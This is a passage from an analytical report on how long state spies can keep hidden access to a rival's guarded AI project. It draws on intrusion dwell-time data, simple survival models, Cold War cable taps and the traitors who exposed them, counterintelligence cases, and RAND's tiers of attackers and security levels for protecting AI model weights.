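Snake relied on a worldwide chain of infected computers to pass messages back to Russia. Its long use is good evidence that a determined service can keep a tool useful for decades, but weak evidence about networks that such a chain can't reach.

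### What the figures from companies can tell us

Firms that investigate break-ins publish the most systematic data on dwell time, which is how long intruders go undetected. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google-owned Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of work in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, an implant that attackers put on equipment where ordinary security software can't run, averaged 393 days.

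The 14-day median is almost useless for judging how long a spy can stay hidden, because it includes so many criminals who don't want to. A gang that locks a company's files has to announce itself to demand a ransom. Mandiant reports that in 44 percent of ransomware cases, the attackers told the victim about the intrusion.

The espionage figure is more relevant, but the true figure for a guarded government network could be higher or lower because such a network differs from a company's. A single unexplained message may stand out on an isolated network, whereas a spy's traffic can hide among the messages a company's computers exchange with the outside world all day. The guarded network probably also has fewer users and closer monitoring. But a state is likely to save its best tools and most patient staff for such a target, and an implant that seldom communicates gives a security team little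 to detect. The network's owner may also trust the air gap too much, as South Korea's military did.

Even for companies, investigators often can't tell when an intrusion began. Many organizations keep their activity logs for only 90 days. If one of them finds an intruder after 393 days, the logs from the first 303 are gone. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) adds that BRICKSTORM runs on devices with very little storage, which leaves few traces to examine. The statistics therefore probably understate how long some intruders stayed.

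### The cases nobody has counted

These figures leave out access that nobody has discovered. Kaspersky was sure that the 30-odd victims it had identified were only a small part of the total. An operation that is still running will enter the record only when it ends, if ever, so a count made today leaves out many of the longest operations and makes hidden access look shorter-lived than it is.

Secret discoveries can make hidden access seem to last longer than it does. A counterintelligence service that finds an implant in its second month may remove it without telling the public, so the short stay goes unreported. The service may also leave the implant running and watch it. Anyone who knew the age of the FSB's Snake malware but not about the American investigation into it would have credited the FSB with nearly two decades of undetected spying.

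Most failed attempts are missing too, since neither the attacker nor the target has much reason to publicize them. Their absence makes getting in look much easier than it is, but it doesn't change how long access lasts for those who get in.

A made-up example shows how these gaps can combine. Suppose a spy service tries 100 times to enter isolated networks and fails 50 times. Defenders secretly find 30 implants after six months each, another ten become public after four years each, and the last ten run undetected for ten years. The median successful stay is six months, but the public would know of only ten of the 100 attempts and might conclude that access usually lasts four years. The average successful stay, 3.1 years, is fairly close to the public figure only because the missing short and long stays happen to offset each other.

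The known cases prove that hidden access can last for years. Nobody outside the spy services knows what share of operations last that long, so outsiders can't use the known cases to estimate the odds for a new one.

### A simple model of survival

A model can still show how the odds depend on what one assumes. The simplest one gives hidden access the same risk of discovery every day, however long it has already lasted:

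S(t) = exp(−λt)

Here S(t) is the chance that the access survives until time t, and the hazard, λ, is the rate at which access is lost. If the median life is three years, λ is ln 2 divided by 3, or about 0.23 a year. The chance of surviving 18 months is then exp(−0.23 × 1.5), or 0.71.

A state spying on an isolated project usually needs several things to last at once. Suppose it depends on an insider, an implant and a channel for getting messages out, each with a median life of three years. If their risks are independent, the chance that all three survive 18 months is 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.35. The hazards add up, so the median life of the whole arrangement is only one year.

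If searching for files and sending them out doubled every hazard, each link's chance of lasting 18 months would fall to 0.50, and the chance that all three last would fall to 0.13.

These inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the median. If the median were Mandiant's 122 days instead of three years, a single link would have a 4 percent chance of lasting 18 months.

A constant hazard is also unrealistic. An intruder is probably most exposed at the start, while exploring an unfamiliar network. Operations also differ in quality. If half are careless, with a median life of six months, and half are careful, with a median of ten years, about 51 percent would survive the first 18 months. Most of those would be careful operations, so 81 percent of the survivors would last another 18 months. Access that has already lasted a while is therefore more likely to continue than new access.

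The risk of losing access can also jump suddenly. When the NSA replaced the Moscow embassy's equipment in 1984, it removed the devices hidden inside, regardless of how long they had gone unnoticed. A defector or a complete replacement of a project's servers could end access just as abruptly. If a spy service knows that the servers will be replaced in year four, a smooth curve will give it the wrong odds of still having access in year five.

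It is also doubtful that the insider, the implant and the channel fail independently, because one search could uncover all three. If they always failed together, they would amount to a single risk, and the chance that all three last 18 months would be 0.71 instead of 0.35. The chance in real operations is probably between those figures.

Shared risk matters most for backups. Suppose the state has two insiders, two implants and two channels, and needs only one of each. If all six fail independently, it has a 0.76 chance of still having a working set after 18 months. If finding any one of them leads investigators to the rest, the chance falls to 0.13, much lower than with no backups. Soviet atomic spying included both arrangements, since Fuchs and Greenglass shared a courier while Koval worked in a separate network.

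### How much does spying add to the risk?

No public data show how much activity raises the hazard, so the doubling is a guess. Several cases suggest the increase can be large. Both Agent.btz and ProjectSauron were discovered through their network traffic, while MI5 found nothing on Fuchs during the months he was inactive.

Careful use can be fairly safe, as Montes's roughly 220 to 340 meetings with Cuban handlers suggest. If each meeting had carried a 1 percent chance of exposing her, she would have had a 3 to 11 percent chance of getting through them all. At 0.1 percent a meeting, her chance would have been 71 to 80 percent. Her real risk was therefore probably well below 1 percent a meeting, though she is only one spy, and less fortunate ones had shorter careers.

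How long access lasts seems to depend largely on whether the spying looks like ordinary work, as Montes's reading did. An implant that copies a whole archive creates activity with no innocent explanation, and the copying may take weeks. A state that only wants to know how a rival's AI project is going could best keep its access by taking very little.

### Damage is harder to hide

Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) offers a theory of why covert cyber sabotage so often disappoints. Such operations exploit flaws in a system that someone else designed and owns. The attacker has to find a suitable flaw, use it unnoticed, gain control of the right part of the system and keep that control until the damage is done. An owner who discovers the intrusion before then can usually delete the malicious code and repair the flaw.

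Maschmeyer argues that these demands force the attacker to trade off three things:

- Speed is the time from starting an operation to its effects.
- Intensity combines how severe the effects are with how many targets they reach.
- Control covers both the system and what happens when the attacker interferes with it.

An attacker who hurries has less time to study the system, and so makes mistakes or gets caught. Seeking larger effects also makes discovery more likely, because the attacker needs to reach more machines or more sensitive ones. Careful preparation reduces both risks but can take years. Stuxnet took about five years to develop, and a Belarusian antivirus company still found it in June 2010 because it had spread far beyond Natanz.

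He tested the theory on five disruptive operations against Ukraine that analysts attribute to Russia, using technical reports, leaked documents and interviews with 23 people in Ukraine. He chose the conflict because Russia had unusual advantages there, including a similar language, spies inside Ukrainian institutions and familiarity with much of the equipment. If the trade-offs limited Russia despite these advantages, they should also limit attackers elsewhere.

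| Operation | Preparation | Discovered early? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | No | Staff restored the system within 20 hours, before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Yes | About 230,000 people lost power, for up to six hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Yes | Part of Kyiv lost power for 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Yes | Lasting destruction of data, including far outside the intended targets |
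| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | No | Limited disruption that did not spread out of control |

Only NotPetya, a self-spreading program that destroyed data, measurably harmed Ukraine's economy. Maschmeyer attributes the scale of the damage to the attackers' loss of control over the program. The 2016 attack could in theory have damaged equipment permanently, but the attackers got the network addresses wrong.

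Discovery does not always end access. In the 2015 case, all the affected power companies had found the intrusion months before the blackout, but none reported it or acted on it. Maschmeyer concludes that the attackers succeeded mainly through luck. A state AI project with a security service on site would probably respond faster, but its security staff would still have to recognize what they had found and persuade managers to interrupt work.

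The evidence fits the theory reasonably well, but five operations in one conflict are a small sample, and analysts attribute four of them to the same Russian group. Maschmeyer also rates the 2016 attack as more intense than the 2015 one because of what it might have done, although its actual effects were smaller. If he had scored it by results, the 2016 attack would have been less intense despite more preparation, contrary to the theory's prediction.

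### Is secrecy a fourth part of the trade-off?

In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Jason Healey (2022) accepts the trade-offs but argues that secrecy should be included as a fourth variable, and that attackers decide how much of it they need. The Russian service behind the SolarWinds operation moved slowly to stay hidden, while Chinese hackers who broke into more than 30,000 email servers seemed to care little about being noticed.

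Healey also thinks Maschmeyer underrates attacks that reach thousands of organizations at once and the combined effect of many smaller attacks. He adds that new technology has often favored attackers, and that few defenders could afford the best AI-driven protection.

In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) replies that the theory already includes secrecy, as the condition that makes the other three hard to achieve. He notes that both of Healey's examples were cases of spying, while the theory concerns operations that alter or damage something. According to Maschmeyer, the Chinese hackers began with a small, quiet campaign and expanded it after a security company detected them. If so, the threat of losing their access encouraged them to use it more heavily.

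Healey's version is more useful for long-term spying, because a state that only reads a rival's files is not trying to produce an effect but still has to decide how much secrecy to risk for how much information. Maschmeyer's version applies better to slowly interfering with an AI project or stopping it on command. Even in those cases, Healey's point about technology has become more important since 2022, with the arrival of AI tools such as Artex. But attackers who use such tools for speed give up stealth, the kind of trade-off both Healey and Maschmeyer would expect.

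### Weapons that expire

A hidden way into a network can stop working even if no one discovers the intruder, because the owner may replace the machine or install a routine update that happens to close the flaw. Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that the ability of cyberweapons to do harm is temporary to a degree and in ways that set them apart from other weapons. How long that ability lasts depends on the kind of flaw, the access and the code that does the damage, and on the skills and habits of both sides.

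Smeets thinks this favors great powers. Others, though not Smeets, have claimed that every cyberweapon works only once. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* disputes this. An attacker can reuse a method, sometimes on the same victim, until the victim has noticed the attack, found the flaw, analyzed the code, and written and installed a repair. Updates often reach isolated networks late, so a method may stay usable longer there than on an ordinary office network.

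Smeets suggests that the short life of these weapons may also help explain why states have used them less than spying tools. A spying tool can be useful from its first day, while a weapon kept for a crisis may no longer work when it is needed. Checking whether it still works requires some contact, which adds to the risk of discovery.

### Why hidden access makes an awkward threat

A state might want to deter a rival by warning that it can disable the rival's AI project. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) explain why this is difficult when the ability depends on secrecy. The threat can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. If the state only claims to have the ability, the rival may think it is bluffing. If the state proves it, the rival can find the weakness and fix it. Tanks and missiles don't have this problem because they still work after the enemy learns about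 them.

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long suggest that leaders ask how replaceable a secret capability is and how easily the rival could counter it. In 1983 the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defense radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The United States had other sources, and changing the Soviet system would have been slow and expensive. In the early 1980s it reportedly kept quiet about CANOPY WING, a program for disrupting Soviet military command systems, because the Soviets could have repaired the weaknesses fairly easily. Green and Long's summary states more generally that states are more likely to reveal a capability that they could duplicate and that the rival might struggle to counter.

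Access to a guarded AI project is usually hard to replace and easy for the rival to cut off. The spy service may have spent years placing one insider or implant and have no replacement. The rival, once warned, can arrest the insider or disconnect the machine within hours. Both problems are reasons to keep the access secret, which makes it useless as a deterrent.

Deception offers a partial solution. Green and Long write that the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn in the 1980s that American stealth aircraft worked, but misled it about how. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, likewise recommends showing what a weapon can do while hiding the technical details.

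A spy service could try something similar by quoting secret test results to the rival that produced them, without explaining how it got them. But the rival could list the people and machines that held those results. If compartmentation had kept the list to 30 people and two servers, the search would be fairly short. A service with two separate ways in could give up one as proof and keep the other, but the search for the first might also turn up the second.

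Holmes also warns that a weapon kept completely secret may fail when its owner uses it, because nobody has practiced with it in realistic conditions. The attackers' mistake with the Kyiv power grid suggests how easily this could happen. A state could practice on a copy of the rival's system, but it would need detailed and recent knowledge of the original to build one.

In a crisis, a government might reveal its access. Jensen argues in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* that states might disclose secret capabilities as a substitute for direct military action, to reduce the risk in a standoff, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. Healey imagines Russia restarting every computer it had infected through SolarWinds just after a warning speech by Putin. Maschmeyer doubts that such a signal would be worth the intelligence Russia would lose, since the victims would then probably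 remove its access.

This problem affects the covert part of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction much more than the open attacks. A threat to bomb a power plant remains credible after the rival hears it, but a threat to use an implant loses force as soon as the rival starts looking for the implant. The state that made the threat may not know whether the search succeeded.

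## What has counterintelligence stopped or uncovered?

Counterintelligence, the work of finding, blocking and deceiving a rival's spies, has ended several operations that no inspection of the equipment had caught. When a government suspects that a rival is inside one of its networks, its security service can investigate the people who use the machines as well as search the machines themselves. Sometimes the service also has an agent in the rival's spy agency who can tell it where to look.

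### What a security service adds to technical defenses

Vetting means checking people before they get access to secrets and periodically afterward. In 1983 the CIA forced out Edward Lee Howard, an officer about to leave for Moscow, after a lie detector test revealed petty theft and drug use. But it had already trained him for its Moscow operations. He lost access to files but still remembered their contents, and the dismissal gave him a grievance. According to *HOWARD, EDWARD LEE* (2010), an online reference entry, he sold secrets to the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, in September 1984. The CIA would have lost much less if it had tested him before briefing him.

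Following people is useful even when it catches nobody. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025), a study in the CIA's journal, reports that conditions in Moscow limited face-to-face meetings between CIA officers and their sources to about four to seven minutes. Ana Montes, by contrast, met her Cuban handlers regularly around Washington for years.

Close surveillance takes a lot of people. At one point in 1985 the FBI had more than 200 agents working on Ronald Pelton, a former NSA employee. At that rate, watching everyone on a project with 1,000 staff would take 200,000 agents. A service therefore needs a reason to suspect someone before it can watch them this closely.

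Controlling travel keeps employees away from places where a rival can talk to them at length. It also lets a service bring a suspect within reach. Smithsonian Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, We Still Don’t Truly Know Who Betrayed These Spies* describes ruses meant to draw home three Soviet officers who were secretly working for the West in 1985. Oleg Gordievsky, in London, was summoned to Moscow to confirm his promotion. Sergei Bokhan, in Athens, read in a cable that his son was in trouble at military school. Leonid Poleshchuk, in Nigeria, heard that his family had a rare chance to buy an apartment in Moscow. Bokhan had just heard that his son was fine, so he fled to the United States. Gordievsky went home, where the KGB drugged and questioned him, but British officers smuggled him into Finland. Poleshchuk also went home, and the Soviet Union executed him in 1986.

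Physical searches, like the one that found the altered typewriters in Moscow, don't need a suspect, but they can mean replacing tons of equipment.

A service can also send a rival a double agent, someone who pretends to spy for the rival while working for the service. The service learns from the rival's questions what the rival doesn't know, and the rival's officers spend time on a source who will never help them. Orleans says the KGB used double agents heavily but found it hard to supply them with convincing material. A double agent has to hand over some true secrets, and KGB officers feared being punished later if a superior decided they had given away too much.

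### Three taps and the people who betrayed them

The most direct way to find a hidden tap is to learn about it from someone on the other side. In three Cold War cases, a human source revealed that American or British intelligence had tapped Soviet communications lines that nobody could reach by ordinary means.

| Operation | Began | Ended | Who betrayed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin tunnel | May 1955 | April 1956 | George Blake, a British intelligence officer |
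| Ivy Bells, an undersea cable tap | Early 1970s | 1981 | Ronald Pelton, formerly of the NSA |
| CKTAW, a buried cable tap near Moscow | About 1981 | 1985 | Probably Edward Lee Howard, formerly of the CIA |

#### The Berlin tunnel

The tunnel was a response to an earlier betrayal. In the late 1940s American codebreakers could read several important Soviet code systems. In 1948, with help from its agent William Weisband, Moscow changed many of its codes and moved much of its traffic to other channels. The CIA and Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, then looked for a way to reach the telephone cables the Soviets used instead of radio.

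The CIA and MI6 dug a tunnel about 450 meters long from West Berlin into the Soviet sector and tapped cables there. The CIA's *Berlin Tunnel* (2024), an official account, says that collection began on May 11, 1955. George Blake, an MI6 officer spying for the KGB, had told the Soviets about the project while it was still being planned. The KGB let the tunnel operate anyway, because closing it at once might have led investigators to Blake. On the night of April 21–22, 1956, after heavy rain had damaged the city's telephone lines, a repair team dug up the tunnel and pretended to have found it by accident.

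The tap had run for a little over 11 months. It yielded 443,000 transcribed conversations and 1,750 intelligence reports, and the CIA and MI6 needed more than two years after it closed to finish processing the material. Later research suggests that the KGB did not fill the lines with false information, as many writers had assumed. Faking traffic on such busy lines would have been very difficult, and any mistake could have alerted the listeners and endangered Blake. The KGB also seems to have underestimated how much the tap was collecting.

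The CIA has an interest in calling the tunnel a success, and public assessments of what the agency learned from it rest almost entirely on one internal CIA history. Even so, the case shows that a network's owner who knows about an intrusion may still lose real secrets through it. The KGB accepted that loss and got five more years of information from Blake, whom Britain arrested in 1961.

#### Ivy Bells

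From the early 1970s, American submarines tapped a Soviet military cable on the floor of the Sea of Okhotsk, off the Soviet Union's Pacific coast. Divers placed a recording device on the cable, and submarines returned to collect the recordings. In 1981, satellites photographed Soviet ships, including a salvage vessel, anchored over the cable. Divers from the USS *Parche* then went to retrieve the device and found it gone.

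Pelton had filed for bankruptcy in April 1979 and left the NSA that July. The following year he telephoned the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered his services. He had a nearly photographic memory, and KGB officers questioned him for about 44 hours at their first meeting in Vienna. In all, he received $35,000 plus expenses.

The FBI recorded Pelton's calls to the Soviet embassy in 1980, but nobody identified his voice until October 1985, after the KGB defector Vitaly Yurchenko gave the Americans a lead. Pelton confessed to two FBI agents in a hotel room, partly because he thought they wanted him as a double agent. When they asked him to mark the tap on a map, he marked a spot far from the right place. But the Soviets wouldn't have needed an exact position, since they could follow their own cable along the seabed.

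#### CKTAW

Spyscape's *The Nuclear Superhighway*, a dramatized podcast, tells the story of CKTAW through James Olson, a former CIA officer who took part. In the 1970s the CIA picked up stray signals from a microwave link between the Soviet Defense Ministry and a nuclear weapons institute at Troitsk, near Moscow. The Soviets realized the link was vulnerable and decided to replace it with a buried cable. But the Americans had heard them discussing the cable over the microwave link, and satellites photographed the trench as workers dug it.

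Olson and his wife Meredith trained for about a year to work under KGB surveillance in Moscow. While Meredith kept the watchers' attention, Olson slipped away in disguise, climbed down a manhole and sampled the signals on each cable. His equipment picked up signals through the cables' metal covering without piercing it, so a repair crew would have found no damage. Specialists installed the tap in about 1981.

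The tap worked for about four years, in a city where the KGB followed American diplomats every day. Olson blames its loss in 1985 on Howard, whom the CIA had trained for the operation. That is plausible, but after Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen confessed, the CIA revised its view of the damage Howard had done. Either Ames or Hanssen might have caused some of the losses that investigators had blamed on Howard.

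#### The risk on the intruder's own side

In all three cases, the weak point was on the American or British side. Even if a tap is silent and undamaged, the chance of exposure grows with the number of people who know about it. Suppose 100 people know, and each has a one in 2,000 chance per year of telling the rival. If those chances are independent, there is about a 39 percent chance that somebody will tell within ten years. With 50 people, the chance is about 22 percent. In a survival model, this is a separate hazard that the intruder can't reduce by taking fewer files.

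The list of people who know about an operation also tends to grow, because staff who retire or change jobs still know the secret, as do those who trained for the operation but never took part. Pelton and Howard had both left their agencies before they approached the KGB, and Howard had never worked in Moscow.

These cases probably make betrayal look more common than it is. Trials and confessions made the traitors famous, whereas a tap that Soviet technicians found on their own may have ended without publicity.

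### How the KGB hid the source of its discoveries

A service that learns about spies from its own agent has to use the information without exposing that agent. The KGB waited to act on Blake's information but did not wait with Ames's. According to Orleans, Ames sold it the names of more than a dozen Soviet sources on June 13, 1985, for $2 million. By the end of 1986 the CIA knew it had lost most of them, and ten of the people the KGB uncovered in this period were executed.

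The CIA was bound to look for a traitor after losing so many sources so quickly, so the KGB gave it other explanations for the losses. Between March and October 1986, somebody calling himself a KGB officer sent six anonymous letters to a CIA officer in Bonn. They claimed that the KGB had got into the communications of the CIA's Moscow station. CIA staff spent much of the year testing for technical penetration and found none.

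In May 1987 a KGB officer, Aleksandr Zhomov, approached the CIA's Moscow station chief, Jack Downing, on the overnight train to Leningrad and offered to spy for the CIA. Zhomov supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow. He warned that the KGB was about to send a series of false volunteers. When they appeared, the CIA pretended to believe them to avoid exposing Zhomov, and they took up most of the station's time. He then gave the CIA an accurate list of the sources it had lost, and said the KGB had caught them through brilliant surveillance and American mistakes.

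CIA officers generally assumed that the KGB never used its own staff as double agents, because they might really defect. Orleans thinks Ames had probably told the KGB about this assumption. Zhomov also set up the contacts so that nobody could question him at length. He left papers in Downing's car about once a month, and his job gave him no excuse to travel abroad.

There were warning signs. He said he was saving his best information until the CIA got him out of the country, but he never asked when that would be. Some CIA managers had doubts from the beginning. In July 1990 the agency gave him a false passport and a route through Estonia to Helsinki, but he didn't come. Soon afterwards CIA staff saw him openly taking part in surveillance of the new station chief.

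Zhomov had kept the CIA occupied for three years. It is less clear how much he protected Ames, whom the FBI did not arrest until February 1994. In October 1986, before Zhomov appeared, the CIA had set up a small unit to look for a traitor. Orleans finds that its officers never accepted his story as fact, but worked only from public material because the CIA's files on the case remain classified.

If an insider in a rival's agency reveals an implant in an isolated network, the security service protecting that network could stage a routine equipment upgrade to remove the implant. The rival would lose its access without learning that it has a traitor.

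### The loss of the CIA's network in China

The CIA suffered another collapse a quarter of a century later. China killed at least a dozen of its sources from the last weeks of 2010 until the end of 2012, according to former officials quoted in The Irish Times' *China stifled US spying by killing at least 12 CIA informants*. Two of those officials put the number killed or imprisoned at 18 to 20. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) later reported that dozens were executed. China has not published its own account, so these figures all depend on what former American officials told reporters.

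Investigators disagreed about the cause. Some suspected a traitor in the CIA and focused on Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former case officer living in Hong Kong. FedSmith (2019) summarizes the Justice Department's case. Lee left the agency in 2007. In April 2010, two Chinese intelligence officers offered him $100,000 and promised to look after him for life, and from May they sent him requests for secret information. A court sentenced him to 19 years in prison in November 2019.

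The losses began about six months after the first requests, so the dates fit. But Lee's conspiracy conviction does not establish that his information led to the arrests. He had also been out of the agency for three years, so he would have known little about anyone it had recruited since.

Other investigators thought China had broken into the system that the CIA used to communicate with its sources, which would explain why China found so many of them. Compartmentation limits how many sources any one officer knows about, but a flaw in a communications system can expose everyone who uses it. Foreign Policy reported that the system was flawed and had helped expose the sources.

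A third group, according to a *New York Times* article that Small Wars Journal republished, argued for a combination of the two. A traitor might have identified one or two sources, and China could then have watched how they communicated and looked for the same pattern elsewhere. This seems the most natural reading of the public evidence, which gives reasons to believe both parts, but it is still a guess. If Lee alone were to blame, most sources recruited after 2007 should have survived. If the communications system were to blame, sources who never used it should have survived. Only the governments involved have the lists of sources needed to check.

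The KGB's letters of 1986 also show why it is so hard to tell whether a traitor or a technical failure is to blame. The side that made the discovery has a strong reason to encourage the wrong answer. Nobody has publicly shown that China did this.

Whatever the cause, Chinese counterintelligence took about two years to break up a network of sources that the CIA had spent much longer building. This is strong evidence that it can find human sources, but only indirect evidence that it can find an implant on an isolated computer network. However, an operation that depended on recruited insiders would face the same investigators.

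### North Korea and the limits of getting in

Two reported American operations against North Korea failed before they had gained any access to lose.

Around the time of the Stuxnet operation in Iran, the United States tried to attack North Korea's nuclear weapons program with related malware, according to a Reuters report republished as The Star's *US tried Stuxnet-style campaign against North Korea but failed* (2015). Infosecurity Magazine's *US Tried to Fire 'Stuxnet' Malware at North Korean Nuke Plant* reports that the developers designed the code to activate on computers with Korean-language settings. But the NSA could not get it onto the isolated computers it needed to reach. IEEE Spectrum's *Stuxnet-Style Virus Failed to Infiltrate North Korea's Nuclear Program* attributes this to the agents' lack of physical access.

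Natanz had an air gap too, so the air gap alone doesn't explain the different outcomes. But Iran had outside engineering firms that attackers could infect. North Koreans needed police permission even to own a computer, and very few could use the internet (The Next Web, 2015). An attacker there would have had far fewer outside computers to infect and far fewer people who might carry the code in.

Lawfare cautions that Reuters had much thinner sourcing for its report of the attempt against North Korea than the *New York Times* had for its original account of Stuxnet. It also raises the question of whether North Korea knew about the attempt before reading of it in the press. If it didn't, the country's general isolation and policing stopped the operation without anyone detecting it. Few countries that depend on a large technical workforce could tolerate such restrictions.

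The other operation took place in 2019, during nuclear talks between the United States and North Korea. The *New York Times* reported in September 2025 that Navy SEALs had approached the North Korean coast to plant a listening device that would intercept Kim Jong Un's communications. The plan was so risky that it needed the president's approval, according to AFP's *US Navy SEALs botched secret 2019 mission in North Korea* (2025), and the team practiced for months. The SEALs abandoned the mission after a North Korean fishing boat appeared and several civilians died.

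Task & Purpose reports that the *Times* spoke to two dozen people familiar with the operation and that the Defense Department declined to comment. In February 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed one of the reporters, Matthew Cole, to try to learn his sources, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The government probably wouldn't do that over an invented story, though the subpoena doesn't confirm every detail.

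A chance meeting with a fishing boat ended this mission, and North Korean counterintelligence played no part. But the United States probably had to take such a large risk because North Korea is so isolated. In a more open country, a passing fishing boat would not have mattered, because a spy service could have sent a technician posing as a tourist or a businessman.

A successful operation in North Korea would probably have stayed secret, so two failures can't show that the country is impossible to enter.

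### China's accusation about its National Time Service Center

On October 19, 2025, China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence and counterintelligence agency, accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an. The center produces China's standard time and provides timing services for communications, finance, power, transport and defense. These systems use accurate time to synchronize distant machines.

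According to Bloomberg Law's *China Says It Found Evidence of US Cyber Attack on State Agency* (2025), the ministry alleges that from March 25, 2022, the NSA exploited a flaw in a foreign brand of mobile phone to take information from the center's employees, and that from April 18, 2023, it used stolen login details to enter the center's computers. Fortune (2025) reports that the ministry said the NSA then used 42 kinds of "special cyberattack weapons" against several internal networks and tried to get into a key timing system between 2023 and 2024.

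The reports published at the time rest on the word of the ministry making the accusations. CGTN's *China reports seizing solid evidence of US NSA cyber intrusion* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster, calls the evidence conclusive. Fortune, however, points out that the ministry said in its post that it had evidence but didn't include any. TechInformed reports that the US embassy in Beijing declined to address the specific accusations.

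The accusation is plausible, because the NSA conducts such operations and attacking employees' phones before using their passwords is a sensible way to approach a protected institution. But the ministry had reasons to publicize the case whether or not it was accurate, since doing so embarrassed Washington and warned Chinese staff about foreign phones.

The ministry said that the NSA had entered computers at the center, but said only that it had attempted to enter the key timing system. It described only potential disruption. None of the news reports describes the networks as air-gapped, so even if every detail is true, the case offers little evidence about isolated networks.

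The dates would be informative if anyone could confirm them. Nearly 13 months passed between the alleged attack on the phones and the alleged use of stolen passwords. The public announcement came more than three and a half years after the first intrusion, but the ministry may have discovered the operation much earlier and watched it.

### Why strong services still miss spies for years

The KGB learned of the Berlin tunnel before digging began, yet Gordievsky spied for Britain for 11 years and Bokhan for the CIA for ten. Both were Soviet intelligence officers, among the most closely watched people in the country. But they also served abroad, where they could meet foreign handlers more safely than in Moscow.

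American services have been just as uneven. John Walker sold the keys to US Navy code machines to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until 1985. The NSA learned that the KGB had set up a special department to recruit foreign code clerks, with 20 people working on North Americans alone, and concluded that somebody was probably giving away keys. It began designing a part to make the machines safer, but didn't know whom to look for. In November 1984 Walker's former wife told the FBI about him. The bureau did nothing until agents in Norfolk, Virginia, took the report seriously. The FBI then caught him within months, using telephone taps and a large surveillance team.

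Spies typically go undetected for years and are arrested soon after investigators get a lead. Yurchenko's defection led the FBI to Pelton and Howard in 1985, and a French warning prompted the search for the altered typewriters. A service can assign hundreds of people to a lead, but without one it has to rely on routine checks, which Montes passed for years.

An intruder therefore can't judge the danger only by how good the rival's counterintelligence service is. The same service might know about an operation from the start or miss it for a decade, depending on whether it has the right source. An intruder who loses access also may not find out why. Gordievsky, Bokhan and Poleshchuk all came under suspicion in May 1985, but Ames insisted he didn't name them until June 13. Ames may have misremembered, since he drank heavily before his meetings with the KGB. But the FBI agent who ran the Ames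 case told Smithsonian Magazine that the dates "just didn't work", and investigators established that neither Howard nor Hanssen had known the identities of all the sources lost that year. Milton Bearden, a former senior CIA officer, is convinced there was another traitor whom nobody ever found.

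## How would a state-run AI project be protected against spies?

Until a security service has a lead, it relies on a site's existing protections. A government with its own AI project would probably keep those protections secret. The most detailed public plans come from researchers advising private AI companies, and much of their advice would also suit a government project.

### What the project would have to guard

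Model weights are the easiest of the project's secrets to keep in one place. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) puts leading models' weights in the terabytes and projects that they will grow. Many people may use a model, but few need to read or copy the whole file, so the project can keep the weights on a few guarded machines.

A research idea is much harder to contain. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper. Some of the most valuable take only a few sentences to explain. A thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen idea, but can then apply it to one model after another. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance. At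 that rate, a rival two years behind on methods would need eight times as much computing power for the same result.

Computer code is harder to steal than ideas but easier to steal than weights. It is too long to memorize, but it fits on a memory stick, and engineers have to change it constantly, so copies end up on many machines.

Training runs need protection from interference as well as theft. Someone who altered the data or code could spoil months of work, and someone who merely learned that a run had succeeded could warn a government considering sabotage. RAND's 2024 report covers neither danger, only the theft and copying of weights.

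The project could not cut itself off from the outside, because it would need a steady supply of chips, data, software and staff. If it ran 100,000 AI chips and 5 percent of them failed each year, it would need about 14 replacements a day, possibly from factories in other countries, and people to install them. Other crews would come in to repair the power and cooling systems. Developers also get much of their training data from public sources or commercial suppliers, so a rival could plant something in it.

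### RAND's five levels of attacker

RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers by what they can spend on a single operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups |
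| 4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Leading state hacking groups and many spy services |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

Level 3 also includes insiders acting on their own, who have little money but a lot of access. Level 5 specialists have skills years ahead of anything publicly known and can use networks of access their state has built over decades. The leading states can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year, but only a handful at level 5. A rival government's main AI project would be a strong candidate for a level 5 operation.

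RAND defines five security levels, each meant to stop the attacker category with the same number. A system at one of the first four levels can "likely" stop the matching attacker. RAND describes SL5 more cautiously, as a system that people could plausibly claim would stop most operations by attackers in the fifth category.

The report lists 38 routes by which an attacker could try to reach the weights. Some are everyday hacking, such as exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, placing a spy among job applicants, tampering with equipment, reaching an air-gapped network and, at the extreme, taking over the building by military force. RAND generally included a route only if there was evidence that someone had used it, most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or several experts said it had been used in secret.

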